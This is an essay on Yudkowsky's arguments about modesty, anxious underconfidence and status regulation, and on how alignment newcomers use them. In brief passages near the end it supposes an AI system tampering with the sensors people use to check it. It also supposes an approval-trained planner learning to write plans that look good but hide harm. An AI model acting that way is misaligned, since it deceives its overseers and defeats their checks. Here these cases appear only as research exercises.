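# Yudkowsky on Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence, and the Use of His Argument by New Alignment Researchers

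## The dispute over modesty behind Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions already working on a problem. Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher. His employer, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book. He also posted it chapter by chapter on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, and on the forum of effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who look for the most effective ways to help others.

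Most of the book is economics and theory of knowledge. Yudkowsky turns to psychology only in the last chapter, "Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence". He suggests that fear of failing, and an impulse to put down people who reach above their standing, keep many people away from ambitious work. A supplement, the dialogue *Hero Licensing* (2017), connects the same ideas to his AI work and his fiction. Newcomers to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have drawn encouragement from these texts, while critics object that the texts give outsiders an excuse for overconfidence. The psychological claims are hypotheses from Yudkowsky's own observation, and they rest on a longer argument about whose judgment to trust.

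### Where an outsider can do better

Yudkowsky's example of a contest an outsider has no hope of winning is predicting the short-term price of one heavily traded share relative to another. Funds pay physics PhDs to work on such prices, reward them for results, and learn quickly whether they were right. Anyone who finds a systematic error of 1 percent can make a billion dollars, and the trades that earn the money also correct the error. So an amateur who thinks a big company's share is obviously too cheap should doubt their own reasoning, because professionals would probably have already bought a real bargain and pushed up its price.

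Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the Bank of Japan. Reading economists' blogs had convinced him that the Bank was creating too little money, and a friend asked how he could know better than its governors. He answered that the governors earn no bonus when the economy grows, nobody else controls the money supply, and an outsider who sees the mistake cannot profit from it because share prices already reflect the bad policy. Such an error can therefore last for years. Soon after the exchange, the Bank set out to double the money supply under a new governor, and Yudkowsky reports real growth of 2.3 percent where output had been falling.

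Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example is weaker than he makes it. One reader of the chapter pointed out that Japanese output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, not far behind 2.0 percent in the United States. Yudkowsky also notes that Nobel laureates had criticized the Bank, so someone who always defers to the best economists could have reached his conclusion without trusting their own grasp of economics.

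Still, the case shows what he means by an *inadequate* institution, one that leaves valuable, feasible work undone. He defines adequacy relative to a price. For example, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken every obvious opportunity of that kind. An inadequate field is *exploitable* when a particular person could do the neglected work and succeed. Both judgments depend on the observer, and *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017) explicitly defines efficiency and exploitability that way, so a field closed to one person may be open to another.

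Yudkowsky uses a toy model of academic research to explain why many inadequate fields are not exploitable. In the model, researchers take on any project that yields two citations per day of work, and funders pay for anything that brings them enough prestige. A cheap project that would save many lives but yields neither citations nor prestige does not get done. If only the researchers had poor incentives, a single altruistic researcher could find a willing funder and do the work. When the funders' incentives are poor too, an altruistic researcher who sees the gap finds no money, and an altruistic funder who sees it finds no qualified researcher.

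Yudkowsky's example of a gap he could fill himself is the treatment of his wife's severe winter depression, which a standard lightbox had not relieved but a stay in sunny Chile had. He strung up 130 LED bulbs at home for about $600. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly went away the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. This is one patient with no control, and he writes that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. The low price matters more to his argument than the result, because trying the lights was easier than working out whether an amateur was qualified to try them.

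Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, admires this part of the book in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, but doubts that bad incentives explain most failures. He estimates that in about two thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, one person could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If his experience is typical, studying a field's incentives will miss many of its failures.

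### Modesty as a rule

Robin Hanson's review of the book, *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), described it as "really two separate books, tied perhaps by a mood affiliation". One of the two attacks what Yudkowsky calls *modest epistemology*, the view that one should hardly ever trust one's own reasoning over that of experts or the majority. His clearest example is the software developer Hal Finney, who made the majority's opinion his default on most issues. Some readers wondered who else believed this. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* agrees with the book's advice but finds it fairly obvious, and reports never having met the extreme modesty the book opposes.

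Modest people rely on a real finding about prediction. A person takes the *inside view* when they estimate their chances from the details of the case at hand, and the *outside view* when they start from how similar attempts, called the *reference class*, have gone. Yudkowsky cites a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, who asked one group of people to describe their Christmas shopping plans in detail. That group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Students were further off. They expected to hand in work ten days early but handed it in one day early, even though they said, when asked about past assignments, that they usually finished one day early.

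Yudkowsky (2017), in *Blind Empiricism*, the book's fifth chapter, accepts all this for shopping and homework but denies that it carries over to new situations, where the causes differ and nobody can say which past cases count as similar. Two people who disagree will then each pick the reference class that suits them, which he calls reference class tennis. Peter McCluskey, in *Book review*, thinks Yudkowsky goes too far, and cites Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied unusually accurate forecasters. Tetlock found that they look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique, and he advises balancing the two views, whereas Yudkowsky tends to set them against each other. Tetlock has the better evidence on this point, since he measured forecasts against outcomes and Yudkowsky is generalizing from a few conversations. Even a loose reference class gives a starting figure that can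 be adjusted for the details of the case.

Yudkowsky makes his main objection in the next chapter, "Against Modest Epistemology", where he tries to state modesty as a formal principle, which he calls Rule M. The rule applies to everyone who fits a broad description, such as "I reason better than most people". That description fits both a man who trusts only the Bible and a woman who uses Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If the people it fits have an average fallibility of F, Rule M requires each of them to put their own fallibility at F and disregard whatever sets them apart, because all the others think they are special too.

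This breaks a basic requirement of probability theory, to use all the evidence one has. Someone who knows Bayes's rule should estimate the probability of being accurate given that knowledge, *P*(accurate | knows Bayes's rule). Rule M allows only the average accuracy of everyone who thinks well of their own reasoning. It also leads to odd conclusions, such as that its followers should now be only 67 percent sure of being awake, by Yudkowsky's reckoning, because people often believe they are awake while dreaming. A superintelligent AI following the rule would have to conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital, because most of those who have believed themselves vastly cleverer than any human were psychiatric patients.

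### Lewis's defense

These examples refute Rule M, but they are less effective against the position Gregory Lewis defends in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which came out two weeks before Yudkowsky posted "Blind Empiricism". Lewis defends a strong version of modesty, in which one's own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally capable person. On LessWrong, where Lewis published under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky's phrase meant only this strong version.

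Lewis argues from symmetry. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have shared all their evidence. Adam gives a probability of 0.8 that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. A bystander who knows only this has no reason to favor either of them and should say 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, a bystander who splits the difference will make smaller errors than one who always leans toward Adam. Adam knows everything the bystander knows about who is the better judge, so he should also say 0.6. Seeing the leaves himself gives him no reason to favor his own estimate, because his 0.8 already reflects what he sees and he would be counting it twice.

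The gain from averaging grows with the number of people. If individual guesses scatter around the truth with standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent guesses has a typical error of σ/√*n*, which is about a third of one person's error with ten people and a tenth with a hundred. The formula holds only if the guesses are independent and free of a shared bias, which averaging cannot remove. Simple averaging also fails when people hold different pieces of evidence, as Lewis shows with an example from Finney. Two coins have both landed heads, and two people have each seen a different one. Each gives a probability of ½ that both are heads, so the average is also ½. Once they hear each other's figure, however, both can be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero.

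Lewis thinks amateurs should adopt the expert consensus where experts exist, and hold no firm view if the experts are split. He asks anyone who has spotted a bias in the experts, "How are you better?" Ideology may well distort economics, but an amateur economist has an ideology too and knows less economics.

Yudkowsky answers that he never assumed he was born with a better brain. He learned methods, practiced them and watched how he and other people performed. He does defer to others when past results justify it. His colleague Anna Salamon once told him to improvise a lesson, but he spent two months on a lesson plan, which flopped. After that he became slow to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. He also challenges modest people to explain why they don't believe in God when most of humanity does. Lewis gives theism a probability of 0.1. He discounts the majority view because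 believers do not form their opinions independently, and he gives more weight to the better informed.

That reply requires somebody to decide whose opinions are independent and who counts as informed, and Lewis concedes that this work starts to resemble the inside view. He also concedes that few philosophers share his strong modesty, which means a consistent follower ought to give it up, so he exempts the principle from itself. Both he and Yudkowsky therefore use their own judgment at some point. They disagree about how often it should overrule a consensus, and the answer depends on track records that neither supplies. Lewis's impression is that good contrarians are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

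Lewis distinguishes between what a researcher believes "by my lights" and what they judge to be true all things considered, which matters a great deal when choosing what to work on. A researcher can believe an idea by their own lights while judging that, all things considered, it is probably wrong. Pursuing it may still be worthwhile, because if many people in a field follow unlikely leads, there is a fair chance that one of them makes progress. Even strong modesty therefore allows the attempt, though Lewis doubts that most people could bear to spend a career on ideas they think are probably wrong.

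Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, raises a different objection. Yudkowsky writes that he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates accomplishing great deeds. Alexander calls these artificial goalposts, because the point of modesty is to avoid blunders. He gives the example of his father, who used to leave every time-share presentation convinced, and was saved each time by remembering that other convinced buyers had regretted it. Yudkowsky partly answers this in the book by saying that its readers are not average people and needn't reason as if they were. Alexander grants that this is probably true of the readers, and compares the book to an investment guide that recommends buying lots of stocks and comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett.

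### Why the motives come last

Yudkowsky saves his chapter on motives until after he has discussed modesty as an idea. He writes that one should first discuss a claim as if it had fallen from the sky on a USB stick, and only then ask what drew people to it, because starting with the psychology poisons the well. He adds that even if modesty were correct, people should take care not to confuse it with the emotions that make it attractive. Because the two questions are separate, Lewis's symmetry argument would be no weaker if every modest person were frightened, and a reader who agrees with Lewis can still think that fear keeps people from trying things they could do.

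Some alignment research improves the behavior of current models, and a newcomer can often test whether a change helped. The hard problems concern how to get systems more capable than humans to reliably do what people want, when their operators may be unable to foresee or check what they do. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 almost nobody worked on alignment, and asks whether he should have inferred that there was nothing useful to be done. Interest has grown a good deal since, but researchers still have no agreed method for the hard problems. Aaronson remarks that his own field, theoretical computer science, is full of well-defined problems that a complete outsider can get credit for solving. A newcomer to the hard problems of alignment has no such list. The experts disagree, past attempts are few and hard to compare, and it may take years to find out whether an idea was any good. With so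 little to judge an idea by, people ask whether they are good enough to try, and often whether anyone will let them.

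## Anxious underconfidence: the fear of trying and failing

While writing his chapter on motives, Yudkowsky talked to someone who wanted a job at a startup to learn how to run one. This person had programmed in every previous job but would not call themselves a programmer, and had no public code to show employers. They thought they would need three months of practice problems, or perhaps a training course, before they could face an interview like Google's. Yudkowsky suggested trying one interview first to see how it went.

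He often gives advice like this to counter what he calls *anxious underconfidence*, a fear of trying and failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. He compares it to social anxiety, in which someone may be terrified of a party because they might stammer if a stranger speaks to them, even though the stranger would soon forget about it. To judge whether a fear is excessive, he asks what a calm third party would expect to happen. If the interview went badly, the would-be founder would lose an afternoon and learn which questions to practice.

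### How the fear goes untested

Yudkowsky thinks people usually rule out anything they might fail at before weighing it, and that often the option never occurs to them. A reader of his dialogue *Hero Licensing* described something similar in a comment. The reader had long considered quitting their day job a serious possibility, but had never estimated how likely any of their creative ideas was to succeed because they "felt not allowed" to. When they finally made the estimates, they decided they had neglected the ideas for too long. But they had just read an argument for that conclusion, and they didn't say whether any of the ideas worked.

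Yudkowsky's other case is someone who liked physics but set out to become a nurse, because they were sure they could succeed at nursing. This example is less convincing than the interview, because a failed attempt at a physics career can take years, and a secure job is worth something even to a person who doesn't fear failing. They could have tried physics at little risk by taking a single course.

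People can then use the outside view as a respectable reason not to try. Someone who fails at what similar people usually manage can defend the attempt by pointing to everyone who succeeded, while someone who fails at something more ambitious may look stupid for having tried. Yudkowsky suspects that this safety is part of the outside view's appeal. But a forecast can be correct even when someone likes it for a bad reason, so the sign of a fallacy, in his view, is that someone predicts their own failure and never checks, even when checking would be easy and harmless.

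One version of Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that anyone who can't remember failing in the last six months isn't attempting difficult enough things. Several people have told him the rule was the most important thing he ever said to them. Someone who takes on only projects with a 95 percent chance of success will get through ten of them without a failure about 60 percent of the time. With a 50 percent chance of success on each project, they would do so about once in a thousand tries. A spotless record therefore suggests that someone is demanding near certainty before they start, and is passing up long shots that would be worth far more than the effort they take. The rule suits people who attempt many small things, but a researcher six months into a risky two-year project may not have had a chance to fail yet.

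### Encouragement or caution

Yudkowsky estimates that about 90 percent of the advice he gives in person is to be more ambitious, and about 10 percent is a warning against overconfidence. He says the ratio holds for men, women and nonbinary people, and for people of high and low status. This is an impression from his own conversations, and people who are sure of their plans have less reason to ask him for advice. He also cites the psychologists Bodenhausen, Macrae and Hugenberg, who wrote in 2003 that people correcting for a bias can overshoot if they misjudge its size, so someone who has read a lot about overconfidence might become underconfident.

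On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the chapter objected that overconfidence is much more common than underconfidence. If half of a group is 90 percent sure of a claim and the other half is 90 percent sure that it is false, only half of them are right, so on average they are badly overconfident. The reader added that overconfidence is rewarded, because people follow confident leaders and employers prefer applicants who oversell themselves. Another commenter replied that groups differ. Yudkowsky calls internet commenters overconfident, and his own figure of 90 percent describes people he meets in person, many of them effective altruists or readers of LessWrong.

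The reply also appealed to an experiment in which Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humor, grammar and logic (*Unskilled and Unaware of It*, 1999). Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed they were at the 62nd, while the best students placed themselves too low. This fits Yudkowsky's claim if the people he talks to are unusually able, but it is little help to a newcomer, who doesn't yet know which group they belong to.

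Research on difficult tasks explains more of the disagreement. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) gave 82 people a series of 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard. The participants estimated their own scores and the score of another participant. On hard quizzes, they tended to overestimate their own scores but rank themselves below others. On easy quizzes, they tended to underestimate their scores but rank themselves too high.

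Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't involve fear. Suppose someone expects the typical score on a quiz to be 5 out of 10, but the quiz is so hard that everyone gets 2. She can tell she did badly but not exactly how badly, so she guesses that she got 3. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 4. She has overestimated her own score but still ranked herself below people who did no better.

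The hard problems of alignment resemble a very hard quiz, so a newcomer could easily wrongly believe that other people are more capable and also overestimate the chance that their own idea will work. Yudkowsky and his critic may therefore be describing the same people. Such a newcomer needs encouragement to apply for a position and caution about the idea they would work on there. If they rank themselves low because they lack information, it would also help them to hear how often established researchers get stuck.

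### What alignment writers took from the argument

Lawrence Chan, then an evaluations researcher at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, applied Yudkowsky's term to newcomers in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). He had met a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from two training programs, SERI MATS and REMIX. Many more were too scared to apply for any research job after one bad conversation with a senior researcher. Chan speculates that much of this comes from anxious underconfidence and from wanting to have an excuse ready, since people who expect little of themselves cannot be disappointed.

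His argument about evidence is stronger. Reviewers in the first round for Berkeley's AI doctoral program are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. A senior safety researcher, whom Chan does not name, looked back on meetings with 60 junior people and rated how promising each had seemed then and seemed now. On a ten-point scale, where most ratings fell between 5 and 8, the average change was 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37. So the first impressions were about right on average but often wrong about individuals. Of the two people who now looked best, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, which may have made them look more accurate than they were.

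Experienced researchers also disagree about research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they were highly confident in. Even on the 92 remaining pairs, estimated agreement was 77 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

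A single rejection should count for little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a third of a program's applicants would make good researchers, and the program accepts 20 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. An applicant who knew only these figures would put their own chance of making a good researcher at 33 percent. A rejection would lower that to about 30 percent, while an acceptance would raise it to 67 percent. Applying is therefore a good test, because an acceptance would raise the estimate far more than a rejection would lower it. Rejections do add up, however, and five independent ones would lower the estimate to about 17 percent.

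Chan also writes that in 2015 a workshop organizer told him he was probably not good enough at math to contribute to AI safety, and that OpenAI later turned him down twice for internships without an interview. Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center by 2023, told him that she never got an interview for a big technology company's internship and twice came close to being fired. These cases show that people can recover from early setbacks, but not how often they do, because Chan collected the cases from people who had recovered.

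Like Yudkowsky, Chan spends far more time encouraging people than holding them back. His observation is only partly independent of Yudkowsky's, because he moves in the same circles and had read the chapter. He also warns that many people need the opposite advice, particularly those who already push themselves hard.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, is concerned with permission more than fear in *How I do research* (2019), which links to *Hero Licensing*. He tells readers to forget whether they have "the license or background" to solve a problem, and says that as a beginner he was too fascinated to remember that he wasn't allowed to. He makes an exception for people who lack the basics, since it would be silly to work on uncertainty about logical facts without knowing elementary logic. Turner thinks people rarely lack the basics without noticing, because when they do, their thoughts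 keep returning to the same confusion.

Another post that links to the dialogue, a 2022 Effective Altruism Forum essay about its author's impostor syndrome, recommends frequent honest feedback. After a week's work, the author used to hear two inner voices, one listing a few mistakes and a finished project, the other insisting that everything was a disaster. Her supervisor's comments kept matching the first voice, so she came to trust it. Even criticism helped, because she had usually expected it. A commenter on a similar post, *my experience with imposter syndrome*, writes down forecasts before hearing back from employers, such as a 10 percent chance of reaching the next round and a 1 percent chance of an offer, which makes applying feel like running an experiment. Both methods turn vague dread into a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, which is the step Yudkowsky says anxious people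 skip.

### Flinching away from hard problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes a reaction that looks like anxious underconfidence but may have a different cause. His imaginary newcomer, Carol, is working on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. She realizes that the system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors. For a few seconds she sees nowhere to start, so she turns back to an easier problem and afterwards finds a reason why it was the right one to work on.

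Wentworth thinks selection steers the field toward easy problems even more than flinching does. Newcomers who pick hard problems make no visible progress and leave or run out of money, while those who pick easy problems have results to show and get more funding. He also thinks people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc can see where to start, so they don't flinch. If he is right, Carol mainly lacks technical skill, and telling her to be braver won't fix that.

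Commenters disputed how much flinching explains. One thought a much bigger and more common problem was that people never ask what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. They had met very capable people who could probably make progress on hard problems but hadn't thought much about which solutions would help. They also blamed AI companies for hiring good engineers, who then choose problems that suit engineers. Another commenter asked whether the flinch happens at all, since pointing out a new difficulty tends to win approval. Someone answered that it does, and that five years earlier people had openly said the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat. That answer describes a deliberate decision about money more than a flinch.

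Another commenter, who teaches people how to think through problems, sometimes tries to bring about Carol's blank moment on purpose. Students who have been thinking aloud fall silent, and the teacher believes the real work starts then. Carol's few seconds of blankness may therefore be weak evidence about her ability. Nobody in the exchange had counted how many newcomers give up at that point or asked them why.

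### A cheap test

A newcomer to alignment whose mind goes blank can start with a low-stakes exercise called builder/breaker. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the hard problems, recommends it in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). The researcher proposes a way to make a powerful AI system safe, then looks for the fundamental reason it would fail. Benson-Tilsen advises beginners to work mainly on complete plans, because someone who works on one component can assume that another will handle the difficulty. He suggests breaking five plans, doing something else for a while, then inventing one or two more and breaking those.

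Suppose a beginner proposes that a powerful AI system should only write plans, and that people should approve each plan before anyone carries it out. To look for a flaw, she imagines a plan too complicated for people to check. If training rewards the system for winning approval, it will learn to write plans that look good, including some that are harmful in ways people miss. She adds a second AI system to review the plans, but then she needs a reason to trust the second system, which is the same problem she had with the first.

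Benson-Tilsen would advise her to generalize boldly from the failure and then attack the generalization. She might conclude that no plan can work if its safety depends on people recognizing bad output. She could then object that some output is easier to check than to produce. For example, a computer can verify every step of a formal proof that no person could have written. So she narrows her claim to output that nobody can reliably check, and starts the next round with a better question.

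All this takes an afternoon, and the plan is expected to break, so a beginner has little to fear. Turner works similarly, breaking a solution, finding out exactly why it broke, and starting again. Hope can also interfere. Benson-Tilsen warns people to notice when they secretly hope an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators or funding.

The exercise has no answer key, and a beginner may accept a shallow objection or miss the fatal one. A chatbot can't yet reliably replace an experienced critic. The AI model Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 60 percent of the proposal comparisons that Baig and colleagues collected. A few afternoons of builder/breaker can show someone whether they enjoy this kind of thinking and improve at it, but not whether they will ever solve anything.

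### When the fear is proportionate

The diagnosis of anxious underconfidence fits only when people would lose little by failing, and someone who works full-time on the hard problems can lose a lot. Benson-Tilsen doesn't especially recommend doing so. He expects people who work on these problems to have less funding, mentorship and collaboration than people whose work is easier to evaluate, and to make some sacrifices. He would rather hear someone say that they don't want to sacrifice so much than watch them take a loosely related job and pretend it addresses the hard part. One commenter on Wentworth's essay had spent months at a time on the hard problems, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. A calm third party would expect another attempt under the same conditions to go badly.

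A person can therefore be too afraid of sending an application and still be right to fear quitting a job. Savings, dependents, a visa or a history of depression affect how much harm a failed year would do, but they don't make it dangerous to spend an afternoon on builder/breaker. Benson-Tilsen advises people to keep a way back open where they can and to commit to no more sacrifice than they must.

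In the comments on his post, he describes an intermediate step he has suggested to about ten people. They would keep a job or a university place, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and write about it. If they made progress, they could do more and perhaps look for funding. He doesn't know whether the plan has worked for anyone, except perhaps a few people, including himself, who ended up doing research at MIRI. He guesses that most people who try it adopt their employer's opinions or lose the energy for sustained thinking of their own. The more direct test would be to pay newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation, which he concedes is expensive for everyone involved.

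## Status regulation: who is allowed to attempt important work

Other people may still object when a newcomer who has overcome the fear of failing attempts important work. Yudkowsky thinks the objection often comes from *status regulation*, the impulse to put down anyone who seems to claim more standing than others think they have. He thinks this impulse also makes the fear worse, because failing in public hurts more when others thought you had no right to try.

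### Why an ambitious aim can give offense

Yudkowsky starts from the premise that a group has only so much status to go around, so a person who takes a large share is in effect taking it from everyone else. He therefore expects people to react with quick hostility to anyone who acts above their rank, a reaction he calls a slapdown.

Yudkowsky expects people to discount argument when they judge someone's rank and to look for signs that are harder to fake. If a few clever sentences were enough to gain high rank, everybody would learn them, and slapdowns would be useless. He cites work by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby on a logic puzzle. People do badly when the puzzle concerns numbers and colors, but well when it is about catching someone who breaks a social rule. That is some evidence that people are good at spotting cheats, but it is not evidence that they see an ambitious plan as cheating.

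Yudkowsky understood why a group would punish someone for claiming credit for work they hadn't done, but it took him a long time to see why anyone would mind a person who only hoped to do something useful later. He eventually concluded that people's current status also limits which futures they may associate with themselves. Someone of low standing who says they want to help solve alignment is already taking on a little of the prestige of having solved it, so listeners find the plan impudent, whatever its merits.

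A gentler slapdown is "I can't do that, and you can't either." Suppose a man can juggle two balls but drops the third. He could conclude that he is bad at juggling, which ranks him below better jugglers, or that nobody can juggle three balls, in which case he loses no status and can smile at beginners who still try. Yudkowsky recognized that smile from his Orthodox Jewish parents, who told him that they too had asked many religious questions when young and had grown out of it. A childhood friend, now a lawyer, had parents who said that if they weren't smart enough to be lawyers, neither was their child.

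An alignment researcher who has spent years on a hard problem without success could easily talk like the juggler. But the researcher also knows more about the problem than a newcomer does, and Yudkowsky agrees that some things are impossible. The newcomer can ask where the attempts failed, and a specific answer is useful even if the researcher would hate to see a beginner succeed.

Yudkowsky also says that people who aim unusually high attract heated accusations, while hardly anyone scolds those who attempt less than their record justifies, even though overconfidence and underconfidence are equally mistakes. This fits status regulation, but a simpler explanation is that overconfident people make proposals that others can criticize, which underconfident people usually don't.

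Yudkowsky says he doesn't feel the emotion behind status regulation himself, and compares himself to an asexual person who has worked out that other people feel something he doesn't. He can envy a nice car or resent a horrible person's big house, but he has no immediate sense of who ranks above whom. He built the theory by watching other people, and calls his understanding of it "very imperfect and incomplete".

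Some readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue *Hero Licensing* doubted that anyone is blind to status. One had thought he was in college, because he readily corrected his thesis adviser. He later decided that status had never come up because the two of them agreed about their relative standing. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky once described meeting successful executives who struck him as visibly smarter and "more alive" than ordinary people. On this view, Yudkowsky does feel status but assigns it by his own criteria. Another reader said that to people who perceive status, a senator's importance seems like a plain fact about the world, and that it takes effort for them to notice they are treating the senator differently.

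### Pat, Maude and the hero license

Yudkowsky wrote most of *Hero Licensing* in 2014 but set it in 2010, when he was starting a Harry Potter fan fiction. A fan named Pat Modesto asks Yudkowsky's character what he has written that justifies his hopes for the story. The character replies that Pat is "demanding to see my hero license". A *hero license* is the standing that others expect a person to show before attempting something important.

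Pat is especially indignant to learn that Yudkowsky hasn't read the fourth, fifth and sixth Harry Potter books and looks things up on a fan wiki. A masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky visiting from 2014, says that people confuse reading earlier work to learn what they need to know with reading it to show respect. The distinction is useful to someone facing a long alignment reading list, though a beginner can't always tell in advance which books contain what they need to know.

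The conversation then turns to alignment, and Pat is unexpectedly encouraging. Thousands of authors compete to write the best Harry Potter fan fiction, while in 2010 almost nobody works on alignment, so Pat thinks a useful contribution to alignment is the easier goal. A bystander, Maude Stevens, finds this ridiculous because she thinks fan fiction obviously can't be harder than saving the world.

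Yudkowsky's character agrees with Maude that alignment is harder than fan fiction, but for a different reason. Many different stories could succeed, whereas an idea in alignment has to satisfy many formal requirements at once, with little room for error. The stranger says that neither Pat nor Maude is thinking about the work itself. Pat knows the status hierarchy of fan fiction and feels that it is presumptuous to try to climb it, but has no such feeling about alignment. Maude feels how important alignment is, so a scruffy outsider who hopes to contribute offends her.

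Maude defends her reaction by giving several reasons why the problem can't really be neglected. She first says that plenty of people are already working on it, such as ethicists who study what a machine should do when every option harms someone, and economists who study technological unemployment. Yudkowsky's character answers that none of this work helps to specify goals for a system that can search through far more strategies than its operators can check, or to preserve a system's good properties while it modifies itself.

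Maude then says that if the problem mattered so much, Yudkowsky's character wouldn't be nearly alone in working on it. Pat suggests that grants may be hard to get, and she replies that grantmakers must have correctly judged the problem unimportant. Yudkowsky's character points out that the most widely used undergraduate AI textbook discusses it. Maude then supposes that funders have studied it and decided to wait until AI is more capable. He asks where their papers are, since a hundred organizations could hardly have reached the same conclusion without leaving any analysis behind.

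Maude's explanations are inconsistent with each other, since the field can't be both busy solving a problem and right to ignore it. But Yudkowsky thinks that in each one, respected people haven't visibly missed anything important. If they had, a person of no standing could notice the gap and work on it, which Maude finds intolerable. She therefore reasons backward from her feeling about the outsider to a belief that the world's institutions are adequate. The stranger predicts that she will next say the problem is easy, or that advanced AI is centuries away.

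Yudkowsky invented Maude, so her speeches illustrate his hypothesis but don't support it. People can also switch reasons in good faith. The stranger admits that an economist who hears of a simple way to double one's money every year by trading Microsoft shares will look for one hidden flaw after another. But the economist knows why such schemes fail in a heavily traded market, and Maude has no comparable theory about grants. The stranger asks which funder would lose any pay if alignment were important but neglected. If none would, the neglect needs no further explanation.

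Asking whether anyone has both the incentive and the means to fill the gap is more useful to a newcomer than guessing at a critic's motives. It can also show that the critic is right, if someone does have both. Yudkowsky himself speculated in the book about whether a friend defended the Bank of Japan out of respect for its status, and he admits that this left a bad taste in his mouth. He thought the two of them would do better to make bets.

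### What experiments have found

Psychologists have tested parts of this mechanism. In *Punishing Hubris* (2008), Cameron Anderson, Daniel Ames and Samuel Gosling studied people who think they have more status in their group than the other members give them. They compared members' perceptions of one another in laboratory groups, experimentally varied how far people overrated their status, and studied groups outside the laboratory. People who overrated their status were liked less and paid less for their work.

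These results support the first half of Yudkowsky's mechanism, that groups penalize people who claim too much rank. The experiment is especially helpful because it counts against another explanation, that unpleasant people both overrate themselves and annoy others. Most people in the studies judged their own status accurately. In *Knowing your place* (2006), Anderson and other colleagues had proposed that people avoid overrating their status so that their group will keep accepting them, which would explain this accuracy. If so, much of the regulation consists of people restraining themselves, without anyone else having to object.

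However, the participants overrated the standing they already had. Yudkowsky makes the more unusual claim that people also punish someone who doesn't overrate their standing but hopes to do something important later. For example, a newcomer can know that nobody in alignment has heard of them and still want to work on the hardest problem in the field.

Other experiments had the opposite result. Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy (2012) found in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* that people who overrated their abilities gained status. In one study, they gave business students a list of historical names and events, some invented, and asked which they recognized. Students who claimed to recognize invented items tended to have higher status in their project teams at the end of the term.

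The two results are compatible if groups react differently to claims of rank ("I rank above you") and claims of ability ("I know how to do this"). Teammates resent claims of rank, but they may take a claim of ability as a sign of competence when they can't easily check it. Yudkowsky's mechanism works only if people hear claims of ability as claims of rank, and these studies don't show how often they do. The 2012 result also suggests that confidence about a hard problem may win a newcomer admirers, as critics of overconfidence fear.

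A more direct test would show readers the same ambitious research plan, telling some that a professor wrote it and others that a beginner did. The readers would rate how likely the plan was to work and, separately, how much it annoyed them. Among readers who gave the plan the same chance of success, greater annoyance at the beginner would be hard to explain without something like status regulation.

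### Other reasons to object

A LessWrong commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter offered an explanation that doesn't require a special instinct. If a philosopher announced that he would build a safe, superhumanly capable AI within a month, and everyone began to admire him, the commenter would resent it because the philosopher was going to fail and was collecting the prestige in advance. When every expert in a field says that someone will fail, that is also strong evidence that they will. Still, the commenter noticed that if the philosopher made his plans quietly, an expert might tell him that they too had once thought it could be done in a month, which is very close to the juggler's reply.

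If people mainly resent unearned prestige, as this explanation holds, a newcomer can avoid most of the hostility by working quietly and showing results. If they object to the aspiration itself, as Yudkowsky believes, even a modest statement of it will irritate them. His examples rarely separate the two explanations, since his own hopes for the fan fiction were both a long shot and, in Pat's eyes, presumptuous.

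A reader who tried to see the matter from Pat's side reached a similar view. The reader imagined a party where Yudkowsky gets all the attention for a story he hasn't written, while authors who have finished good ones get none. A promised story can sound better than any real one because the person describing it doesn't have to make it work. Smacking down the boast then protects people who have done the work. The reader thought this matters less when nobody believes the boast, and that people can then just ignore the boaster.

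The same reader defended deference by recalling a meetup where a scientist explained what is wrong with science, including bad incentives and studies that nobody can repeat. The reader agreed with all of it but worried that one guest, who seemed to believe in psychic energy, would leave thinking she could ignore science altogether. So the reader kept insisting that the scientific consensus was the best guess available, a claim the reader no longer fully accepts. The reader argued that most people can't tell which parts of science are reliable and can only trust all of it or none of it, and that they are better off trusting it.

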